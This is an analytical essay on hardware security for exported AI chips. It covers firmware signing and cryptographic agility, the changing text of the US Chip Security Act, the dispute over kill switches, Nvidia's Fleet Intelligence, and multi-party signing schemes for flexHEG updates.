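Separate keys and separate memory would not help if the signature algorithm failed. Without stealing a key, an attacker could then forge firmware, licences or attestation reports for any chip that relied on the algorithm, even one with thousands of separate licence checks.

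Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, so the announcement doesn't show that AI chips are affected. But the weaknesses had always existed, and a manufacturer could have built an affected algorithm into silicon years before anyone found them.

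A firmware update can't replace an algorithm in read-only memory, and start-up code that accepts signatures from a broken scheme will also accept forged updates. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports that the National Security Agency has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency also stresses that being able to replace cryptography matters as much as how strong it is.

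A newer algorithm may still need to be replaced later. Post-quantum algorithms are meant to resist quantum computers, which could break many older algorithms. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no systems in use, but a chip with HAWK in its permanent code would have been hard to fix.

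IBM's coprocessor shows how replacement can work. Smith and Weingart put the public-key code in rewritable memory, and the device kept the old copy until it had installed the new one. The device could also create a new key pair, sign the new public key with the old private key, and then delete the old private key. This let it move to longer keys or a different scheme. The move has to happen before anyone breaks the old scheme, because afterwards an attacker could forge the old key's signature on a new public key.

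The permanent code had a separate emergency repair method, based on secret keys, that worked even if the public-key code didn't, but this added another set of secrets to protect. An attacker might also install replacement code with a back door, so the device still needs a trustworthy way to check the replacement.

A chip could instead require two signatures on its firmware, from schemes based on different mathematics, so an attacker would have to break both. This would require more permanent code and make signature checks slower. The manufacturer would also have two signing keys to look after, and losing either would prevent any further updates.

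## What the United States chip-security bills require and forbid

The dispute over location features is mainly about one bill, the Chip Security Act, whose text has changed considerably since May 2025. The first version set the 180-day deadline that CSIS described. It required location verification on exported AI chips and a study of ways to restrict stolen ones. A version from June 2026 would let companies rely on inspections instead of location verification, and no longer mentions restricting stolen chips.

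### The bill as introduced

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) as S. 1705 on 8 May 2025. A week later, Rep. Bill Huizenga of Michigan and seven colleagues introduced the House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), H.R. 3447. The House bill's sponsors were four Republicans and four Democrats.

The Senate bill covers the two export categories for AI hardware, 3A090 and 4A090, and two related ones, 3A001.z and 4A003.z. The suffix .z marks products in an older category that are powerful enough to count as AI hardware. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require location verification on these products before anyone exported them, re-exported them or transferred them within a foreign country. The technique would have to be one that was already feasible when the bill became law.

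The bill accepted any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". But each product had to be "outfitted with" a mechanism that verified its location, so occasional inspector visits would probably not have been enough.

A company with an export licence would also have had to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security promptly if it had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. Tampering included any attempt to disable or fool the location check.

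The bill would also have required the Secretary to complete a study of further mechanisms within a year, covering ways to prevent tampering, "workload verification methods" and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The last phrase is broad enough to include an operating licence or an off-switch. For each method, the study would estimate its cost, its effect on performance, any new vulnerabilities and what it would cost an attacker to defeat it at scale. The Secretary would then have two years to require any mechanism that seemed appropriate, so a bill that began with reporting could have led to enforcement within about three years.

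### The June 2026 version

Huizenga drafted his later text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, as an addition to the annual defence bill. It gives the Secretary a year instead of 180 days to impose the main requirement. That change goes back at least to July 2025, when the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) crossed out the shorter deadline.

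| Time after the Act becomes law | What the Commerce Secretary does |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Must report to Congress on possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 270 days | Must propose regulations |
| 1 year | Must issue a final rule and require a mechanism for exported chips |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | Must assess possible enhancements |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | May require enhancements |

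If the president signed the Act in December 2026, the main requirement would take effect by December 2027. The first enhancements might not follow until December 2030.

The requirement itself is also different. Companies would no longer have to verify where a chip is, only whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". These destinations are the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, and any others the Secretary adds. The amendment lists four kinds of acceptable mechanism:

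- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations, by an American-headquartered company or another organisation the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- timed location checks through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- any other method that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that the chip has not been diverted.

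An "attestation" here is a company's declaration, not a signed report from a chip. An American company that makes this declaration must keep secure, continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company could therefore make the declaration for chips in its own Malaysian data centre without changing the chips. A Malaysian company that owned its chips would probably need audits or timed checks, unless the Secretary judged it reliable.

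The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies. Commerce could, for example, demand timed checks from little-known resellers and accept declarations from large American cloud providers. This discretion would let Commerce apply stricter checks where diversion is more likely, but it also makes the Act's effect on smuggling depend heavily on the Secretary's choices.

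In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a LessWrong post, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. A site that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, as the smuggler in CNAS's Malaysian case did. Rehman was writing about the March 2026 version, but the June amendment has the same wording. Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long. At the pace estimated for 2024 and 2025, smugglers would take about 110,000 chips into China in the extra six months, though location checks would have stopped only some of them.

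### Which chips and what reports

The June amendment covers fewer kinds of product. Although it adds 5A002.z, a category for AI hardware with encryption functions, it leaves out products not designed or marketed for data centres. A gaming card would be exempt even if it were powerful enough to fall under 3A090. Ordinary central processors and network switches are also exempt. The duties fall on companies that design chips, not on factories that only make them for others.

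Chips in the United States are also exempt, so the Act would not affect an American developer's domestic training centre. The rule would cover chips already abroad only if someone re-exported them or transferred them to another user. The Act provides no way to apply the rule to chips that smugglers already have in China.

The duty to report is now left to the Secretary, whose final rule "may" require companies to tell the Bureau when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checking or repairs. This duty would be broader than the original in one respect, because it could cover a chip that stops responding. The original applied only when a company had credible information that something was wrong, which a lack of response might not have provided. A smuggled chip will most likely stop responding, so the change is useful if the Secretary adopts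 it.

Both versions let the Secretary keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The June amendment lets the Secretary request information for this record from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security or distribution. The first version requires this information only from companies with an export authorisation.

Both versions also call for recommendations on relaxing export controls for chips with the required mechanisms. This resembles CNAS's idea of rewarding manufacturers with access to more markets, but it doesn't commit the government to relaxing any controls. The June amendment also lets the Secretary waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if other export powers haven't dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips. Congress would receive 30 days' notice and a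 quantitative justification.

### The rule on kill switches and geofencing

A geofencing mechanism would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The Senate bill as introduced mentions neither geofencing nor kill switches. The version in the House Rules Committee amendment covers both in its "rules of construction", a list of instructions for how officials and courts should read the Act.

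Under the first item in the list, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require chip security mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a covered product, such as "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The item also covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of the product.

This wording establishes only that the Act doesn't order the Secretary to require kill switches. To ban them, the Act would need wording such as "the Secretary may not require". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, overstates its effect when it says that the Act "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms. The passage it quotes as proof only rules out reading the Act as requiring them.

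The Secretary "may" require enhancements after each assessment, so a future Secretary who wanted operating licences could argue that choosing to require them is different from being directed to do so. Chip companies would reply that Congress clearly meant to keep off-switches out of the programme, and they would have a good case. But the Act would not remove any power the Secretary already has under other export laws or stop a manufacturer from adding an off-switch voluntarily.

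### What this means for the four jobs

| Job | Introduced bill, May 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight protection | No requirement | No requirement |
| Location verification | Required within 180 days | One of several ways to meet a requirement due within a year |
| Operating licence | Study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | No specific study; no direction to require a kill switch |
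| Workload limit | Study of workload verification | No specific study |

Both versions of the Act start with reporting but differ in what could follow. The first version listed enforcement as a study topic and obliged the Secretary to act on the results. The later one removes the two study topics closest to operating licences and workload limits, and makes any enhancements discretionary. The Secretary could still study them as "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use, but Congress would no longer be asking for that.

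Neither version requires a single hardware module, and the June amendment gives companies little reason to build one. A company can comply through audits or declarations, which need no particular hardware. If it chooses timed checks, it can use the device key and attestation already on its chips. Under another rule of construction, the Act doesn't direct the Secretary to mandate a location mechanism that requires physical hardware changes.

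The assessments of enhancements must cover ways to prevent tampering, which might later benefit a shared module. The rule about physical changes applies only to location mechanisms, so the Secretary could perhaps require a tamper-evident enclosure, which would not affect the chip's functions. An enclosure that disabled the chip would be much closer to a kill switch. The assessment would also have to consider whether each method might introduce new vulnerabilities.

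### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of H.R. 3447 on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to the official action line reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Chairman Brian Mast said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military.

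The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million on this version from 2026 to 2031. That is roughly $2 million a year, less than the low end of IAPS's later estimate for a dedicated landmark network. If companies used timed checks, they would probably have to pay for most of the system themselves.

The wtfvote.us record lists the committee vote as the bill's latest action. The Act's supporters have instead tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House Rules Committee (2025) posted an amendment that Huizenga drafted in August 2025 for that year's defence bill. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the new defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs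 as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last important approval on 3 December, when he agreed to include all three measures. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, calls it the first time Scott had signalled his support. As of 4 December, negotiators were expected to release the combined bill within days. Both chambers would still have to pass it and the president sign it, and its wording on chip security could differ from the June amendment.

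Of the three measures, only the Chip Security Act could change what a chip does. As Faisal describes it, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, which a location check can't detect. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

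The AI Overwatch Act would also weaken one incentive to build secure hardware. While the ban lasted, a manufacturer couldn't get permission to sell Blackwell chips in China by adding security features, though it might still gain easier access to countries such as Vietnam.

A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward people who report export violations to the Bureau. The Foreign Affairs Committee has passed it, according to the House China Select Committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The bill requires no change to the chips, and an informant might reveal a diversion that a falsified inventory had concealed.

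Support from congressional leaders doesn't guarantee that the measures will survive. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied successfully to have the GAIN AI Act removed from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the current measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing.

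### Whether chip companies can comply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the Act's original sponsors, gave *MIT Technology Review* a different account in November. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions about the safeguards, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

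An unwritten remark reported by a sponsor of the bill is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence for some foreign customers. The association's word "infeasible" is hard to defend for timed checks on current chips. It is even harder to defend for a law that also accepts audits and requires only techniques that are feasible when it passes. "Untested" is fairer, because no published trial has covered a large fleet whose owners are trying to cheat.

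Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified before Scott's committee on 3 December, at a hearing on the oversight of export controls. He told Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written statement, Huang called for industry and government to work together against smuggling and promised to share information with officials. He took no position on whether the law should require location checks.

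Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supports all three measures in the defence bill. Faisal quotes her as saying that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The June amendment wouldn't guarantee that, since a company could comply through an audit or a declaration without tagging its chips. If Congress adopts that version, the argument over feasibility will move to the Commerce Department, which will have 210 days to recommend mechanisms and estimate their cost.

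## Who controls the module, and what that control could be used for

Under one clause, the Chip Security Act would not direct the Commerce Secretary to require kill switches. That clause binds officials but does not affect which firmware a chip will accept. An AI chip runs any firmware signed by its signing authority, so the authority can change the chip's rules for as long as the chip takes updates.

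### From signing firmware to setting policy

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys 10,000 chips in 2027 that report their location but don't otherwise restrict their owner. In 2029 the manufacturer releases firmware that adds an operating licence and, as in Petrie's firmware design, requires no new parts. Once the company installs the update, it can't return to the old firmware, and its chips stop working unless somebody renews their licences.

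CNAS suggests that either the manufacturer or a regulator could renew the licences. Giving them separate keys would not divide the power equally. The chip checks licences with a public key. In Petrie's design, the manufacturer can replace that key in its next firmware release, so whoever signs the firmware can also decide who issues the licences.

A government doesn't need to hold either key if it can put enough pressure on the company that does. Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds on 30 November 2026. Mollman reports that House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours the next day. A buyer in Kuala Lumpur may see little difference between Nvidia holding a key and the US government holding it.

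A signing authority might enforce commercial terms like Nvidia's. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a demand that data-centre partners sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia can make this demand without hardware controls because its partners want more chips. If it controlled operating licences, it could also stop the chips a partner already had from running.

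How much power the authority gains depends on what the module does. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, the international security part of the flexHEG study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that a licence for each device lets a government restrict one particular user. They contrast this with a region lock, which stops any chip that is too far from an approved landmark. The landmarks' owner could decide where chips may work, but couldn't single out one company's chips at a shared site.

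### Whether new restrictions would follow

CNAS sees the ability to add rules later as a benefit. Once the features are in the most powerful chips, it says, they "need not be used immediately" but would allow a quick response to new threats. New chips take years to displace old ones, so a government that waited for clear evidence of a danger before ordering new hardware would probably get it too late.

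For a buyer, the same ability means that the chip's rules could change after the sale. The worry rests on three claims:

1. Shared hardware makes a new restriction cheaper to add.
2. Governments and companies use cheap restrictions more often than expensive ones.
3. Owners can't refuse a restriction that arrives in the same update as a security fix.

The claim about cost is right for operating licences. A firmware version of these licences would take months to develop, whereas a restriction that needs new circuits takes years to reach most chips, which gives owners time to object or look for another supplier. If monthly licences forced owners to install updates, they would have only weeks.

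However, Nvidia alone already signs the firmware for its chips, so it could try to add a licence check without a shared module. The module would make the check harder to evade by adding a usage meter that owners can't reset and by refusing to run old firmware. Some restrictions would still need other hardware. For example, a firmware update can't let a chip monitor its workload if the chip has no circuits for doing so.

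Fleet Intelligence is the best evidence that restrictions spread when they are easy to impose. When NVIDIA introduced the software in December 2025, the headline called it "Opt-In". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* then described a report that cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The November 2026 announcement extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. A voluntary maintenance tool became a condition of doing business in about a year, without any change to the chips.

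That is only one case. It concerns reporting, and Nvidia imposed the requirement through its business terms, not a forced update. There are also counterexamples. Intel abandoned On Demand even though the circuits were already in its processors, and the Chip Security Act's sponsors dropped the study of ways to disable stolen chips. A low cost makes a restriction more likely, but sales and politics also matter.

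More rules might also reduce the overall burden. CNAS hopes that controls aimed at particular users would let the Commerce Department relax controls on whole countries. That would benefit honest buyers, but the hardware does not oblige a government to relax its controls.

The claim about updates is the strongest of the three. An owner can't remove the licence check from an update and keep the security fix, because the altered file would fail the signature check. Today the owner can at least keep the old version, but the CNAS module would prevent that.

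The signing authority decides whether to put a fix and a restriction in the same file. It could release the fix separately, or keep restrictions in a file that needs someone else's approval. Unless the chip's permanent code required this separation, owners would have only the authority's promise to rely on.

### China's questions about the H20

In mid-2025, the Trump administration allowed exports of Nvidia's H20 chip after what CPO Magazine calls intense personal lobbying by Huang. Soon afterwards, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had any backdoor access, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* adds that the regulators were concerned about "tracking and positioning". The obvious source of this concern was the Chip Security Act, which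 American lawmakers had introduced that May.

Nvidia replied the following week, in English and Chinese, with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. In it, chief security officer David Reber Jr. wrote that Nvidia's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia did accept optional software that works with the user's knowledge and consent.

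The parking brake comparison is fair for an operating licence, but not for a timed location check, which can't stop a chip. Reber also listed CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the products that use Nvidia's GPUs, although CNAS's proposal is mainly for data-centre chips.

A denial about today's chips also doesn't cover what a later update might add. Attestation could prove to a Chinese buyer which firmware version a chip was running. But because much of that firmware is closed-source, the buyer would still have to trust Nvidia's description of it, as well as Nvidia's intentions for the next version.

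Fleet Intelligence doesn't contradict Nvidia's denial, because it reports on chips and doesn't stop them. But it no longer fits Reber's description of optional software under the user's control, since a neocloud that needs more chips may feel it has little choice but to use the software.

### What buyers have done since

The documented effects of the H20 dispute are a summons, a public denial in two languages and a further denial from an Nvidia spokesperson. Its effect on sales is harder to establish because Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Even an outright refusal of Nvidia's products would not prove that fear of hidden controls was the reason.

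Some Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports one discovery, which Nvidia played down by calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket". Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million by November 2026.

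These purchases are weak evidence about demand for chips with built-in restrictions, because the signing authority has little power today over a smuggled chip that never receives an update. The black-market price would presumably fall if buyers expected their chips to stop working within weeks.

Buyers in other countries have so far had to decide only about paperwork and reporting. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules that require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, the American server company that is willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence, told Martin that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He complained that honest Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks faced another layer of compliance.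 He objected to the delay and suspicion, not to Nvidia's control of the firmware.

One sales executive's answer can't represent a whole region, but it suggests that some buyers will accept location reporting if it gets them chips. It doesn't show that they would accept a licence that could stop those chips from working. No clear case has emerged of a third country refusing AI chips because of who signs their firmware.

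The larger effects are still predictions. NVIDIA expects kill switches to "fracture trust in U.S. technology". CNAS similarly worries that existing export controls could lead other countries to build supply chains without American companies. Both predictions are plausible, but buyers who distrust American control can only switch if comparable chips are available elsewhere.

### Requiring several signatures

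Petrie and colleagues propose having several parties approve each flexHEG update, so that no single authority controls signing. The guarantee processor stores a list of n approved signers, with their public keys, and the number of signatures it requires, k. In Petrie and Aarne's code for the procedure, the processor hashes the update and checks each accompanying signature against the hash, skipping signers who aren't on the list or have already been counted. It accepts the update once it has found k valid signatures.

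The number of parties that must approve a change can depend on the change. Replacing the whole system might need a large majority, while adjusting a value within a fixed range might need a smaller one. The parties could then lower a training limit from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴ operations fairly easily, but would need broader agreement to introduce a new kind of rule.

An update can also change the list of signers or the value of k. Such an update needs the strictest threshold, because otherwise a small majority could remove the other signers and then pass any update it wanted.

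### A three-of-five example

Suppose the five signers are the United States, China, the European Union, a group of smaller states and an association of chip makers, and that an update needs three signatures. Any three signers could then force a change on the other two. Four of the ten possible groups of three exclude the United States, so four different alliances could impose a rule it opposed. The same is true for each of the other signers.

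When a change needs approval from k of n parties, blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals. Here three of the five parties must approve, so blocking takes three refusals (5 − 3 + 1), and no single party can force or block a change.

A powerful state may not accept rules set by majority vote. Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could vote to slow down a type of chip or model used mainly in one country, or to make a leading country share its technology. They expect major states to insist on a veto, and their own basic design requires every approver to sign. But a veto also lets the approver least worried about a risk block any rule against it.

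Weighted votes are a possible compromise. In the last row of the table, the United States and China have three votes each, the other parties have one each, and an update needs seven of the nine votes.

| Approval rule | Who can force a change | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | The signer | The signer |
| Three of five | Any three parties | Any three parties |
| Five of five | All five together | Any one party |
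| Seven of nine weighted votes | The US, China and any one other | The US alone, China alone, or the other three together |

### When the parties deadlock

Suppose two of the five parties want a stricter limit, two want a looser one and the fifth won't sign either version, so no update gets the three signatures it needs. If the current rules never expired, they would stay in force, but owners could also ignore an update that every party had approved. Aarne and Petrie therefore give each version a limited life, for example three months.

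When that time runs out, every chip locks. Any three parties could threaten to let this happen unless the others made concessions. The threat would be most dangerous from a state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because the lockdown would stop only its rivals' chips.

To avoid this, Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers extend the current version without agreeing on a new one. Choosing how many signatures an extension requires involves a tradeoff.

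| Signatures needed to extend | Refusals needed to cause a lockdown | Parties needed to extend the old rules secretly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

If one signature is enough, a government could publicly approve a stricter limit, then secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of its own data centres. Its chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring three signatures makes this harder, but again lets three parties make demands of everyone else by threatening not to sign. For five parties, two signatures seems a sensible compromise, because a government would need an accomplice to cheat and the chips would lock down only if four parties refused to sign.

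Attestation would help expose a secret extension, since each chip could prove which version it was running. But a government could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each party's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and won't sign two conflicting versions, though they leave the details to further research. An extension also keeps any security flaws in the old version, so a long deadlock would leave every chip exposed to them.

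### Public rules and permanent limits

Multi-party approval protects owners better if everyone can read what the parties have approved, as flexHEG's open design would allow. Petrie and Aarne note that it is easy to prove that a party signed an update by showing the signature. Proving that the party has not signed a secret update would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key.

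Publishing a design may not reveal a subtle weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that rival countries design the hardware together and justify each choice to one another. Each side could also build the protective enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie advise against having each side build the other's guarantee processors, because one side could hide a flaw in the licence check and use it to restrict the other's chips.

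Some limits on the power of whoever controls the module could be permanent. If a chip's full rules expired, it could fall back on a minimal set, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. A small cluster with a slow network connection could always run any computation, and certain approved uses, such as running a model that authorities had found safe, would always be legal. Such a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions.

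A ratchet would allow the rules to be loosened but never tightened. The simplest way to build one is to make updates voluntary, because owners would then install only those that gave them more freedom. This would protect a buyer from new restrictions, but it would also rule out forced security fixes and the quick response to new threats that CNAS wants. Broader promises, such as not unfairly favouring one country, are difficult to turn into code because they can't be reduced to a check a processor can run, such as whether a number stays within a range.

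Using the hardware only for reporting avoids much of the problem. Aarne and Petrie argue that this would add little to governments' power, because owners would know what their chips were being used to prove and could refuse an illegal demand. They also think a treaty based on reporting would probably be more stable than one enforced by chips. If one side cheated, the other could stop complying at once, whereas chips with built-in rules would continue to restrict the side that had complied.

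### Why an American mandate would not supply these safeguards

Aarne and Petrie accept that a worldwide system for controlling computation could give governments considerable power to abuse. They propose several safeguards:

- Participating states would use the system only against real threats to international security, and could write that limit into their laws or constitutions.
- Enforcement would apply to specialised AI chips, not to people's phones and computers.
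- New rules would need the consent of several states.
- A licence from any one of several major states would keep a chip running, so all of them would have to refuse before it stopped.

An American law could easily limit enforcement to specialised chips, and the June 2026 amendment already exempts products not meant for data centres. A mandate alone would not provide the other safeguards. Congress could order Nvidia to put a module on every exported chip, but the chips would still accept firmware with only Nvidia's signature unless the law also required others.

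More signers would not help if they all answered to the same government. If Nvidia, AMD and the Commerce Department held three of five keys, a foreign owner would have good reason to fear that the US government could obtain all three signatures. The guarantee processor can count signatures, but it can't detect whether the signers decided independently.

American chip owners could challenge a new restriction in court or vote against the politicians who imposed it. A Malaysian cloud company has no vote, and a later Congress could change the law without Malaysia's consent. To have protection that didn't depend on American politics, Malaysia would need a say in approving updates, perhaps through a group of smaller states that shared a key.

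Aarne and Petrie respond to critics by arguing that governments convinced of AI's dangers will impose some form of oversight anyway, and that flexHEG could make that oversight more private, transparent and multilateral. This is a good reason to prefer flexHEG to a more intrusive treaty, but a much weaker reason to support a national mandate that leaves one company with the only signing key.

The safeguard on licences also conflicts with export controls. To stop a smuggled chip from working, the United States has to be able to refuse it a licence without another state overriding the refusal. If a licence from any major state, including China, were enough, China could license every chip that smugglers brought in. If only America's allies could issue licences, the arrangement might reassure Malaysia but would not reassure China.

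Sharing control of firmware updates is easier to reconcile with export controls. The United States could keep the power to refuse licences but require signatures from several importing countries for any update. It could then cut off a smuggler by itself, but would need those countries' agreement to add a new kind of restriction to chips they had already bought.
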